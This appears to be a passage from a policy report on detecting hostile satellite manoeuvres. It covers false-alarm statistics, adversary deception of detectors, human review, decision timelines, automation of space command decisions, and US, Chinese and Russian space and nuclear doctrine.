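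Ali and colleagues' method probably missed more than half of the avoidance manoeuvres. It found 197 a day, which they considered consistent with SpaceX's figure of about 275 a day for the whole constellation. But 275 a day matches an older total, the 50,666 manoeuvres that Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives for the half-year to November 2024. For the half-year to November 2025, SpaceX reported 148,696, or about 810 a day, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The five shells held roughly two-thirds of the fleet, so they should have produced over 500 a day. Many of the missing burns were presumably too small to show in TLEs.

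Close passes are common too. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) estimates that in the densest part of Starlink's 550 km shell, two objects would come within 1 km of each other every 22 minutes, or about 65 times a day. India's space agency, ISRO, counted about 160,000 close-approach alerts in 2025 (*Indian Space Situational Awareness Report (ISSAR) for 2025 Released*).

GEO has far fewer suspicious events. In *New Rhythms in GEO*, a CSIS study, Chang and Bingen examined the positions of 109 Chinese satellites from 2016 to 2025. They found at least 75 unusual manoeuvres, about eight a year, all by eight satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *Suspect in space* (2026). Breaking Defense's *The Stellar Dance* (2019) reports, from Russian observations, that US inspection satellites also came within 10 km of five Russian GEO satellites between 2016 and 2018. A Chinese researcher counted at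 least 14 close American inspections of Chinese satellites in less than two years, according to Chen's *Study says US spy satellites approaching China’s high-value space assets*.

The base rate of hostile approaches in GEO depends on what counts as hostile. If uninvited inspections count, a large share of the close approaches there are hostile. If only attacks count, none of the inspections was hostile, and we can infer from past data only that the base rate is low. An analyst and a commander could agree that an approach is probably hostile when one means an inspection and the other means an attack.

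### Why published tests cannot supply the rates

Kwon and Yoon estimate that PairWatch, their detector for pairs of satellites, could compare each of 6,000 objects in LEO with its ten nearest neighbours in about five minutes. They write that their threshold would raise no false alarms among the 60,000 pairs in each scan, but they tested it on only 82 harmless windows.

The rule of three estimates how high the false-alarm rate could be when a test produces no false alarms. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A perfect score on 82 tests is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3.7 per cent, at which one scan of 60,000 pairs would raise about 2,200 false alarms. The true rate may be much lower, but to rule out anything above 0.01 per cent, Kwon and Yoon would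 need about 30,000 harmless windows without a false alarm.

Even the 3.7 per cent limit is probably too low. Some of the windows come from the same pairs of satellites, so they are not independent tests. Kwon and Yoon chose the threshold using the scores of those same 82 windows. The 82 also exclude the TanDEM-X formation, where PairWatch failed.

The detection rate is even less certain. PairWatch caught all eleven real approaches, but by the same reasoning it could still miss up to about a quarter of such approaches. The eleven also involve only two groups of Russian satellites, so they are closer to two independent cases than to eleven.

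A detector can look better in a test than it would be in service if real approaches are more common in the test. In the test outside the formation, 92 per cent of PairWatch's alarms were right at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. That was possible because 11 of the 93 windows (12 per cent) were real approaches. If one window in 10,000 were real, about 1 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be right.

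Researchers fill the gap with simulations, which include only the behaviour they thought to simulate. Kwon and Yoon simulated only sustained inspections and acknowledge that they included no single fast flybys. Buitrago Montenegro checked his analysis of Cosmos 2612 on three simulated approaches and identified the right satellite each time. However, the simulated orbits had less noise than real TLEs, so he treats the check as a test of his decision rules, not of his error estimates.

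More real examples will accumulate slowly. The U.S. Space Force says that Russia deployed probable prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons in five of the years from 2017 to 2025. Even if the Space Force is right about every deployment, there are too few to train or test a detector, and Russia has not used any of the prototypes against another country's satellite.

Harmless behaviour also changes. Starlink's avoidance manoeuvres nearly tripled, from 50,666 in the half-year to November 2024 to 144,404 in the next. De Selding notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had lowered its threshold for moving, so the rise reveals little about how crowded the orbits had become. A detector trained on the earlier pattern might have mistaken this change in safety policy for a sudden burst of activity. Chang and Bingen argue that satellites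 in GEO can no longer be assumed to stay put. Retraining on newer data helps, but it discards part of an already small record, and an operator learns of a change only after the detector has begun to make mistakes.

### Deliberate deception

An adversary who knows roughly how a detector works can hide a hostile move from it, for example by manoeuvring when nobody can observe the satellite. *Dancing Lights in Space*, a CSIS panel discussion from early 2022, describes how the tracking company ExoAnalytic lost the Chinese satellite Shijian-21. The satellite made a large burn, with a dead navigation satellite attached, during the day in Australia, when the company's telescopes there could not observe. A local search failed, and ExoAnalytic had to use its worldwide network of more than 350 telescopes to find it again. China may have chosen the time to avoid observation or because it suited the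 towing operation, but an attacker could use the same gap.

An attacker can also imitate routine behaviour. Ali and colleagues' rule labels a Starlink movement as collision avoidance if a close approach was predicted within a day. Close approaches are so frequent that an attacker could wait for a suitable one and burn then, and a similar rule would label the burn as collision avoidance.

Another method is to repeat odd behaviour until it looks normal. Three of the Chinese satellites in the CSIS study, Shijian-17, Shijian-20 and TJS-3, have moved from place to place throughout their lives, possibly to park beside foreign communications satellites and intercept their signals. A detector that learns each satellite's pattern of life from its own record would treat another such move as normal, but one that compares satellites with each other would still flag it.

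One side can also deceive the other by provoking alarms until its opponent ignores them, as Red can do to Blue in He and colleagues' thought experiment. If each feint looks just like the start of an attack, the detector flags feints as often as attacks. The false-alarm rate f then equals the detection rate d, and by Bayes' rule the probability of an attack after an alarm is still the base rate.

Feints in GEO use only a modest amount of fuel. By the rule for small burns, a satellite needs about 2.8 m/s to start drifting by one degree of longitude a day and the same again to stop. Cosmos 2612 used 117 m/s to tilt its orbit, enough for about twenty such moves. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China’s Orbital Maneuvers Have Space Force Leaders Seeking Better Options*, US officials and company executives say that Chinese satellites in GEO already manoeuvre at high rates and test ways to evade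 threats. That would make an alarm less informative, whether or not China intended it to.

Armies have achieved this effect on the ground. Egypt repeatedly mobilised and held exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973. Israel called up reserves at great expense that spring, but no attack came. In October, Israeli intelligence at first mistook the real build-up for another exercise.

### Whether human review helps

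The usual remedy for false alarms is to have a person check each alarm. This helps only if the reviewer adds information that the software did not have. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90 per cent of real alarms and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false ones. For the detector whose alarms are right 1 per cent of the time, a confirmation raises the chance that the alarm is real to about 8 per cent. If the reviewer confirms every alarm, that chance stays at 1 per cent. Dismissing every alarm would be right 99 times out of 100, so experience encourages reviewers to dismiss them.

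Experiments have found that people often rely too much on automated advice. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

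Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a more military task in an experiment published in 2024. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, some with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Neither experiment tested satellite analysts, so how strongly they would be affected is unknown, especially under time pressure.

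Collision warnings have led to the opposite mistake, a failure to act. In a column for Aerospace America, Moriba Jah, an orbital-tracking specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes that some operators choose not to move their satellites when they receive a warning. He argues that so many warnings are false that operators become desensitised and find them easy to ignore, and that nothing bad has happened so far to those who did.

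At the CSIS panel, Alessandro Cacioni of the satellite operator Inmarsat said that his fleet receives between 15,000 and 18,000 warnings, though he did not say over what period. One of them predicted that an Inmarsat satellite would pass 150 metres from a US government satellite, when the two were about 180 km apart. The Inmarsat satellite uses electric engines and manoeuvres every day, and the warning used a nine-day-old TLE instead of the operator's own plan. Marc Becker, who works on the EU's tracking programme, described the same problem between neighbours in GEO. One satellite makes a small station-keeping burn before the other, and for a while the software predicts that they will drift towards each other.

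Inmarsat built tools to pick out the few warnings that might be real, and it receives no warnings about a neighbour with which it exchanges planned positions. Such exchanges are seldom possible for an adversary's military satellites. Better measurements also helped when a piece of debris passed about 1.5 km from an Inmarsat satellite. ExoAnalytic knew the orbits to within about 33 metres and advised against moving the satellite.

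False alarms do not always lead people to ignore real ones. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts in American air traffic control and found that 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers ignored the true ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic, whereas an analyst checking an alarm about a foreign satellite may have only the observations the software used.

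SpaceX accepts many false alarms because its response, a small burn, uses little fuel and threatens nobody. At its threshold, a manoeuvre has about one chance in 3.3 million of preventing a collision, so nearly all of its manoeuvres are unnecessary. Jamming an approaching satellite on a false alarm, however, would be an attack on a state that had done nothing hostile.

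## How much time a warning leaves for a decision

An analyst who doubts an alarm can wait for another observation if there is time. The weapon largely determines how long an attack takes to affect the satellite after the attacker's first move. In that time, the defenders have to detect the move, assess it, decide on a response and carry it out, so the decision has to fit in the time the other steps don't use.

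### The time each kind of attack allows

Reesman and Wilson (2020), of the Aerospace Corporation, calculated how quickly a missile or a satellite can reach another satellite. Combining these flight times with the detection times of public and commercial trackers gives a rough estimate of how much time each threat leaves for a decision. Military commands do not publish how long they take to assess an alarm or decide, so the last column is an upper limit.

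| Threat | First move to effect | Detection | Assessment | Action | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile against LEO | under 10 minutes | within minutes | finding the target | a burn, if the satellite is in contact | a few minutes at best |
| Missile against GEO | under 5 hours | within minutes | telling a weapon from an ordinary launch | a burn | up to about 4 hours |
| Approach in LEO | 90 minutes to several days | 6 to 8 hours with public data | judging the purpose | a burn, after a wait for contact | days, or none |
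| Approach in GEO | days or weeks | 3 to 22 hours with commercial data | judging the purpose | a burn | days, or hours if the attacker is already near |
| Laser | under a second | after the effect | telling an attack from a fault | too late to prevent it | none beforehand |
| Jamming | under a second | after the effect | minutes to locate, months to attribute | too late to prevent it | none beforehand |

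A missile launch is easy to detect and often easy to attribute, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Kinetic Physical Attack*. Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs to Bridge Tech Gaps* describes an algorithm that spots launches around the world within minutes using unclassified data from American weather satellites. But a missile can reach LEO in less than ten minutes. If defenders take five minutes to notice the launch and work out which satellite it threatens, and the satellite then immediately changes its velocity by 10 m/s, it will be about 3 km from its predicted position when the missile arrives. That may be enough to evade the missile, because the warhead carries little fuel for corrections.

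The command also has to reach the satellite. Passes over a ground station are short, so an operator without a relay link may have no contact with a satellite in LEO at any point during the missile's flight. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega give this as a reason to let satellites respond by themselves.

Defenders have hours to respond to an attack on a satellite in GEO, but the launch is less clearly hostile because the rocket may be delivering a television satellite. An ordinary satellite takes a little over five hours to climb from LEO to GEO. The object is hard to track once its engine stops, so defenders could spend much of that time working out where it is heading.

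Approaches by other satellites vary more in duration than missile attacks. In LEO, a satellite can catch a target on the far side of the same orbit by dropping lower, but this takes at least 18 hours. It can gain at most 10 degrees an hour, because a lower path would take it into the atmosphere. It can also climb and let the target come round to it, which Reesman and Wilson say takes at least four hours. The four-hour route needs two burns of about 500 m/s each, roughly six times what Cosmos 2612 used on its whole approach to ICEYE-X36. Reesman and Wilson expect an attacker to launch straight into the target's orbital plane and close in over many days.

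An attacker has two much quicker options. It can launch an interceptor from the ground as the target's path crosses the launch site. The Soviet Union built one that needed 90 to 200 minutes to get close enough to explode, according to doc.surf's *Anti satellite weapon*, an online encyclopaedia article. It can also attack with a satellite in a crossing orbit, which passes the target at several kilometres per second. At 10 km/s, the satellite covers the final 100 km in ten seconds. Small burns well in advance are enough to turn a harmless crossing into a collision, and the two look alike until the last burn.

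Maneuvers take longer in GEO. Crossing to the other side of the belt takes days even with large burns, and commercial operators usually use a few metres per second of delta-v to change position and take up to several weeks. A satellite moving quickly is therefore conspicuous, unlike one already parked nearby. Reesman and Wilson point out that an attacker may stay close for a long time to seem harmless.

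Lasers and jammers give no warning, since light and radio waves reach GEO in about 0.12 seconds. Any time for a decision comes after the effect, and its length depends on how long leaders can tolerate not knowing who caused it. Locating a transmitter may take minutes, but attribution can take far longer, as in the sixteen-month dispute over Russian interference.

Replacing or inspecting a satellite takes even longer. In June 2026, Rocket Lab launched a satellite for the US Space Force 16 hours and 42 minutes after receiving the order, Albon reported. The satellite then began manoeuvre demonstrations with another spacecraft. A response that fast might get a satellite to a slow approach in LEO before the approach ended, but it would come too late against a missile.

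### An inspector 100 km away

A foreign inspector satellite in GEO that starts 100 km from an early-warning satellite and closes at 5 m/s would reach it in about 5.6 hours. If the defenders notice the approach after three hours, they have 2.6 hours left to decide, but if they notice after ten minutes, they have 5.4 hours, about twice as long.

A warning three hours after the burn is close to the best that trackers manage now. The fastest commercial provider in Schmedeman's study typically took 2.7 hours. The slowest took 21.7 hours, so it would report the burn about 16 hours after the inspector arrived. A ten-minute delay is possible only with close tracking, such as the one measurement per minute that Han and colleagues' filter received in simulation. Few satellites would be tracked that closely unless someone already suspected them.

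The straight line is a simplification, because orbital motion bends the path over several hours. The standard equations for two satellites close together give a first burn of about 5.4 m/s for the same arrival time. For an inspector coming from the west, the burn points more towards the Earth than towards the target, and the inspector dips about 25 km below the belt on the way. Somebody who expected an attacker to head straight for its target could misread the first hour of tracking.

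Early detection also lets the early-warning satellite move away with a smaller burn. To be 10 km from its expected position when the inspector arrives, it needs a burn of about 0.3 m/s with 5.4 hours left, 0.9 m/s with 2.6 hours left, and 17 m/s with ten minutes left. The inspector may follow, since a weapon already in orbit can pursue a moving target more easily than a missile can. Moving may also interrupt the satellite's work, and Reesman and Wilson note that this can give the attacker the result it wanted.

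Reesman and Wilson give 50 km as a separation that a GEO operator might tolerate. An operator who waits for the inspector to cross that line loses half of the 5.6 hours, however good the detection software is. The attacker can also shorten the total by closing faster. At 20 m/s, the inspector arrives in 1.4 hours, before a detector with a three-hour delay would flag the approach.

### Whether faster warning gives leaders more time

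People who want more automation in space commands usually start from arithmetic like this. Bartley Stewart, the data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, wants AI to shorten decisions, reduce the load on decision-makers and make the underlying data more certain. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* quotes him as saying that improving any one of these improves the decision. Shannon Pallone, who manages the Space Force's battle-management programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that speed matters because it reduces uncertainty for decision-makers as quickly as possible.

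Armagno and Crider (2026), two retired American generals, write in *Agentic AI* that the speed of decision will determine the future of space warfare, and that whoever can sense, analyse and act faster than an opponent will control space. They want software agents that draw up courses of action and carry them out at machine speed. Stewart and Pallone could use a saved hour for thinking, whereas Armagno and Crider would use it to act sooner.

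CSIS's *When Is More Actually Less?*, a study of situational awareness and nuclear stability, accepts that good warning can extend the time for decisions and reduce miscalculation. The researchers think Cold War warning systems did so because they were passive. Radars and satellites detected missiles only after launch, so leaders learned that an attack was under way too late to prevent it by striking first. Newer systems are meant to predict what an adversary will do. A forecast that a satellite will attack in six hours gives leaders time to check the forecast, but it also gives them a reason to disable the satellite immediately.

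The forecast may also be wrong if signals are misread or an adversary feeds the system false data. Prediction is still an aim of current policy. In February 2026, Lt. Gen. Dennis Bythewood, who commands the Space Force units that serve US Space Command, made "predictive" space domain awareness one of his themes, according to U.S. Space Forces–Space's *Bythewood* (2026).

The CSIS researchers describe three ways in which better awareness can make a crisis worse. One is that collecting information can look like preparation for an attack. Their examples are drones and cyber intrusions, but the same holds in orbit. A state that wants a closer look at a suspicious satellite may send an inspector of its own, which leaves the other side limited time to decide how to respond. Another is that an attack on a sensor that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, such as an early-warning satellite,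 can be misread.

The third problem is that more information can paralyse leaders, or persuade them to wait for one last, conclusive piece of evidence. They may also dismiss a correct warning because the AI cannot explain it, or because it relies on indicators they would not have looked for. Extra time can therefore lead leaders to delay as well as to rush.

Rivals also react to each other's capabilities. The main example in the CSIS research is North Korea, which might use its nuclear weapons early if it believed that the United States could find and destroy them all. By the same reasoning, a state that expects its satellites to lose whenever speed decides the outcome has a reason to act first, or to blind the sensors that let its opponent act quickly.

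The study describes plausible mechanisms and hypothetical cases but doesn't measure how often any of them would occur. The claim that speed calms a crisis is no better tested. The closest thing to evidence comes from war games. Hayden and colleagues cite a 2020 RAND study in which the speed of AI systems led to inadvertent escalation, but a war game can only show that this is possible, not how likely it is.

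Part of the disagreement disappears when detection, decision and action are considered separately. Faster detection adds time for a decision, unless the attacker speeds up in response. Faster action also adds time: if the threatened satellite can get clear in twenty minutes, its commander can decide as late as shortly before the last twenty minutes. Only automating the decision itself removes the time to think. In GEO, where hours remain after a prompt detection, there is little reason to automate it. Against a missile in LEO, automation may be the only way to respond, but the useful response is to move the satellite out of the way, which does not attack anyone.

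### The Sandia scenarios

In a September 2020 paper, Hayden and colleagues explain more fully the reasoning behind their Sandia National Laboratories slides on false alarms and hostile intent. They ask which properties of an AI system deter attacks and which escalate a crisis, and consider six situations. Three involve a single satellite: an unexpected close approach, a foreign satellite that trails it for a long time, and a trailing satellite that begins to close in. The other three involve a large constellation in LEO that fails all at once, loses satellites gradually, or loses one to a missile whose debris threatens the rest.

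They judge the software on three properties. Performance is how accurately and quickly it recognises a threat and responds. Vulnerability is how easily a malfunction or an adversary can lead it astray. Explainability is how well people can understand which features produced a result. Hayden and colleagues expect these to pull against each other. As a rule of thumb, systems that learn by trial and error perform best and explain least, while classifiers trained on labelled examples are easier to explain but weaker and easier to fool. They estimate the effects of four combinations:

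| Performance | Vulnerability | Explainability | Deterrence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Decreases | Increases |
| Low | High | High | Decreases | Decreases |
| High | Low | Low | Increases | Increases |
| High | Low | High | Increases | Decreases |

Only the last combination has both effects that a defender wants, and in 2020 Hayden and colleagues considered it technically out of reach.

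In the trailing-satellite scenario, Country A's satellite follows a national-security satellite of Country B, and nobody knows why. With the ideal software, B recognises the trailing early, a person approves a slight change of course to test whether it is accidental, and the two satellites part. With software that performs well but cannot explain itself, B also changes course, but A's satellite follows. The software then orders a second manoeuvre, which takes B's satellite close to another of A's. A stops trailing but raises its alert level, because it cannot tell whether B meant the approach as a threat.

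In the two remaining versions, A deceives B's software, and B learns of the trailing satellite only from public reports by commercial trackers. B's late manoeuvre again leads towards another of A's satellites. Tension falls if B sends an explanation, but A again raises its alert level if B sends none.

Hayden and colleagues call their work conceptual and preliminary. Their model is a causal diagram without numbers, and it represents only one country's decisions. The scenarios illustrate the hypotheses but don't test them. For example, the two versions with deception end in much the same manoeuvre, and tension falls in one because the paper assumes that A believes B's explanation. In a real crisis, A might think the explanation was a cover story.

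The paper also conflates explaining to B's commander why software flagged a satellite with giving A a reason to trust B. Software may do the first without doing the second. Both take time, and according to the table of threats, there is plenty of it in GEO but none during a missile attack in LEO. When there is time, the paper suggests announcing a move, because a satellite that avoids one neighbour may alarm the owner of the next. This advice does not depend on the paper's model.

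### What space commands have automated

The Space Force's main effort to automate satellite control is called R2C2, for Rapid and Resilient Command and Control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More* reports that it was already in contact with experimental satellites. An operator can run several versions of a mission, choose one and press a button, and the software uploads the whole sequence of manoeuvres, so the operator doesn't have to send each instruction and wait for a reply. R2C2 speeds up planning and action but leaves the choice to a person. Progress has been slower than the Space Force first planned, and by March 2026 it had moved to a more gradual transfer of satellites onto the system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space RCO Adopts New Approach to Fielding Cloud-Based, Consolidated C2 System*.

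Kelly Hammett, who headed the office responsible for R2C2, wanted to go further and make satellites able to respond by themselves when they detect an incoming attack. He said of such attacks, "We can't have men in the loop responding to those things", because they would come too fast and there would be too many of them. He did not say whether the satellites would only evade attacks or also strike back.

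Other tools help people assess threats. In November 2025 the Space Force asked companies for AI decision aids and a "space attack planning toolkit" through the Kronos programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Wants to Get Battle Management Tools from Lab to Operations Faster* reports that Maj. Allen, whose laboratory works on detecting kill chains, considers shorter decision times particularly important for the staff who must tell threats from everything else. Space Systems Command reported that his laboratory has also shown Welder's Arc, a prototype threat-warning system built entirely from commercial products.

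In November 2025 US Space Command gathered more than 70 leaders for four days to draft parts of its 2026 campaign order with AI tools. Four teams gave three tools doctrine and manuals, and used them to produce a tentative concept of operations and a scheme of manoeuvre. A language model combined the results and staff checked them. One organiser called the process "AI generated, human curated" (U.S. Space Command, *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit*, 2025). A campaign order covers months of activity, so staff could spend days checking it. Someone with twenty minutes left to decide could check much less, and the command has published no trial of these tools under time pressure.

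Bratu and Azcárate Ortega describe an imaginary case in which a generative AI system generates false satellite positions and a military unit relies on them to move a key satellite. The move breaks a communications link with an early-warning system, which then detects a real missile launch late. The software was meant to save time, but its error lost more time than it had saved.

Decisions on board the satellite are further off. According to Payload, two American companies, Sedaro and Shield AI, plan to train AI pilots in simulation and then install them on satellites, which could then compare manoeuvres and carry them out without contacting the ground. These pilots would run on weaker processors than those on the ground and have patchy links. Phillip Cunio of George Mason University, quoted in Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit*, says that a satellite may not have the latest information. It would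 then assess an approach with less context than analysts on the ground have.

Little is public about how Chinese or Russian commands automate such decisions. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega mention WonderJourney, a Chinese satellite that news reports in 2023 described as taking AI into space, but that description doesn't show whether people or software would respond to an approaching satellite. Chinese planners can read American officials' calls for responses without people, while American planners have to guess how fast China can decide, and cautious ones will assume it can decide quickly.

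According to public US descriptions, people still choose among manoeuvres, check AI-drafted plans and judge whether an approach is hostile. Autonomy Global's *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens*, on how the Space Force uses AI, assigns memory-heavy and repetitive work to machines and reserves decisions on lethal force and the conduct of battle for people. This division does not cover hostile but non-lethal responses, such as automatically jamming an approaching uncrewed satellite. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, supports AI pilots for close encounters in orbit, but recommends that policymakers first set limits on what a satellite may do by itself and test the systems rigorously.

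## What military doctrine says to do with a warning

Doctrine, the principles that an armed force teaches its officers, largely shapes what commanders consider doing about a warning. Much space doctrine is public, but the current rules of engagement, which set out who may use force against what, are mostly secret in the United States, China and Russia. The public texts therefore show which responses officers learn to consider, but give much less information about which ones they may order. The American texts are longer and more recent than the others, so the United States can look more warlike simply because it publishes more.

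### The American texts

The main doctrine document is the U.S. Space Force's *Space Warfighting*, a 20-page framework for planners released in April 2025. Its aim is space superiority, which means American forces can use space without serious interference and an adversary cannot. Offensive actions strike satellites, their signals or their ground stations. Defence can be passive, as when operators harden a satellite, spread its work over many spacecraft or move it often. Active defence means using force against an attack under way or imminent.

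Active defence requires a "hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent" and approval from an appropriate authority. The public part of the US military's 2005 standing rules of engagement defines hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force, where imminent does not necessarily mean immediate. Ship and aircraft crews have worked under similar rules for decades and have made some terrible errors. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

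The standard is harder to apply in orbit, where an inspection and the start of an attack can look the same. The Space Force's planners list defence, offence, intelligence, training and resupply among the reasons for flying close to another spacecraft. They want threats identified in near real time and call trusted attribution the basis of deterrence, but they do not say how certain a commander should be before using force.

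The Space Force's wider strategy has three tenets: avoid operational surprise, deny an adversary the advantage of moving first, and campaign responsibly. According to Payload's *Space Force Releases Vector 2025*, the first means keeping good awareness of what happens in orbit, and the second means making a first strike "impractical and self-defeating".

There are two ways to do that. One is to spread a task across hundreds of satellites, so that an attacker gains little by destroying a few and the defender can wait for better evidence. The other is to disable the attacker's weapons before they are used. The framework includes both, and notes that effective offensive action before a threat comes to bear may reduce the need for defence. A false alarm could start a war under the second approach but would do little harm under the first.

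The passages on offence mainly describe fighting an enemy, and none authorises a strike in peacetime. But the framework covers everything from peaceful competition to war without defining where one becomes the other. It also acknowledges that its categories overlap, since an attack on an enemy anti-satellite weapon could count as an offensive strike or a defensive counterattack.

Units normally have wide latitude in how they carry out offensive tasks. Commanders should avoid rules so restrictive that Guardians (Space Force members) hesitate to act. The framework has no matching passage on the danger of acting on a false alarm. It is more cautious about automation. It acknowledges that space warfare relies on automated systems that reduce human decision-making, and calls for detailed analysis of how and when people should take part.

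In December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (White House, 2025), an order that makes it policy to "detect, characterize, and counter" threats to American interests from very low orbits out to the Moon, including any nuclear weapon placed in space. It gave officials 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to put a space security strategy into effect, with a technology plan for finding and countering such a weapon. Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*, interprets the order as emphasizing an attack mission as well as a defensive one. The order's term "counter" could mean anything from moving one's own satellite to destroying someone else's.

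### Chinese texts

China's 2019 defence white paper calls outer space a critical domain of strategic competition and says that China will not attack unless it is attacked, but will surely counterattack if it is.

Military writers have interpreted that promise loosely. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science published in English in 2005, distinguishes a "first shot" in politics from a first shot in tactics. Under this distinction, if another state or group violates China's sovereignty, Chinese forces may fire first on the battlefield and still count as responding. The distinction was written with territory in mind, and no state owns territory in orbit, so it is unclear whether a foreign satellite that shadows a Chinese one could count as the political first shot.

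Dean Cheng, an American specialist on the Chinese military, has summarised other Chinese texts that describe a ladder of space deterrence. Its steps are displaying space weapons, holding exercises, deploying or moving forces, and finally carrying out a limited strike meant to shock the opponent into backing down. The middle steps are signals intended to prevent a fight. A foreign detector would have trouble distinguishing satellites moved into position as a signal from those moved to attack.

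For years, the Pentagon's annual reports on China's military quoted Chinese writings on the need to destroy or interfere with an enemy's reconnaissance and communications satellites, then suggested that navigation and early-warning satellites could be targets too. The suggestion is an American inference that may well be right, but an analyst who treats it as Chinese doctrine will judge a Chinese satellite near an American early-warning satellite more harshly than the quoted texts justify.

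### Russian texts

Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine lists interference with its missile early-warning and space-monitoring systems among the main military threats to the country, and ranks placing weapons in space as a lesser danger. Russian officers pay close attention to the initial period of a war, and expect an opponent to open with massed air and missile strikes guided from space. Unusual activity by American satellites would therefore fit their idea of how a war begins.

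In a 2019 speech about war in general, Gen. Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, described a strategy of "active defence", in which Russia acts quickly to get ahead of an enemy with preventive measures. Russia gave its clearest public warning about space at the United Nations in September 2022, when its delegate said that "quasi-civilian" satellites used in the war in Ukraine could become legitimate targets for retaliation.

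The US Space Force says Russia sees space as a domain of war and expects space supremacy to decide future conflicts, according to *China warns against space 'battlefield' after US says weapons deployed* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The New Indian Express. In the same report, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov calls for the complete demilitarisation of space. But Russia has tested weapons that demilitarisation would rule out, so his statement is better evidence of Russia's diplomacy than of its military plans.

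The United States, China and Russia each describe their own use of force as a response, but each also leaves room to act before an attack hits. The United States allows force in response to hostile intent, China distinguishes a political first shot from a tactical one, and Russia allows preventive measures.

### Nuclear replies to attacks on warning systems

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review stated most plainly that the United States might respond to attacks on NC3 with nuclear weapons. It said the United States would consider using them only in extreme circumstances, which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". The 2022 review, the last before Trump returned to office, dropped that list but kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" and a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range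 of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effect. An attack that blinded the early-warning system could still fall within that range.

Russia's wording is firmer. A presidential decree of November 2024 lists conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including enemy action against critical state or military facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. That condition, which was also in the 2020 version, does not mention satellites, but Raju (2025), in *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space*, a paper for SIPRI, reads it as covering early-warning radars and satellites. The decree also lists reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies, so the nuclear threshold depends partly on the quality of the warning system.

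China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and makes no exception for attacks on its warning satellites. Chinese military texts have been less absolute. A 2004 textbook for the missile force discussed lowering the nuclear threshold if an enemy threatened nuclear facilities with conventional strikes. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* discusses firing back after China has confirmed a nuclear launch against it but before the warheads land. That would be a second strike only if the warning was correct.

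These statements are meant to deter attacks on NC3. They also mean that a government whose warning satellite fails already has a category for the event in its nuclear policy.

### What is now in orbit

On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons". Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, calls this the most direct acknowledgement by an American official so far. Meink would not give the type, number or launch dates, arguing that details would undermine deterrence. A Space Force statement added that space control uses "kinetic and non-kinetic means" and that the capabilities can be used for offence as well as defence.

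The weapons that Meink says the United States has in orbit may be jammers. Samson, of the Secure World Foundation, suggested this in Smith's *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons* (2026), because Russia and China have jammers in orbit and she assumes the United States does too. McDowell also thought jammers likely, according to Xinhua's *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space* (2026). A jammer would leave no debris, and its effects would end when the jamming stopped. But because Meink did not say what type of weapons they are, a cautious foreign analyst has to treat any American military satellite with an undisclosed payload as a possible weapon.

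Samson also fears that the announcement will backfire, because China and Russia can use it to justify their own programmes and the United States depends on space more than any other country. The argument for announcing the weapon is that it cannot deter an adversary that has never heard of it. The announcement could discourage a planned attack and also make an innocent American manoeuvre look more threatening.

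A week earlier, US Space Command had finished Apollo Maneuvers 2026, its first exercise with real spacecraft. *Live-fly exercise advances maneuver warfare concepts* (U.S. Space Command, 2026) describes coordinated manoeuvres by satellites in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits, with allied nations and companies taking part. Gen. Stephen Whiting, the head of Space Command, said that a satellite in a predictable orbit is an easy target and that American satellites need to be able to move.

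Moving unpredictably helps protect a satellite from a missile or from another satellite that is following it. But pattern-of-life detectors flag unpredictable movement, so as American satellites carry out this doctrine, Chinese and Russian software will raise more alarms about them. Deception, which *Space Warfighting* lists as a passive defence, creates a similar problem, because a satellite that hides what it is doing from an attacker also hides it from an analyst trying to establish that it is harmless.

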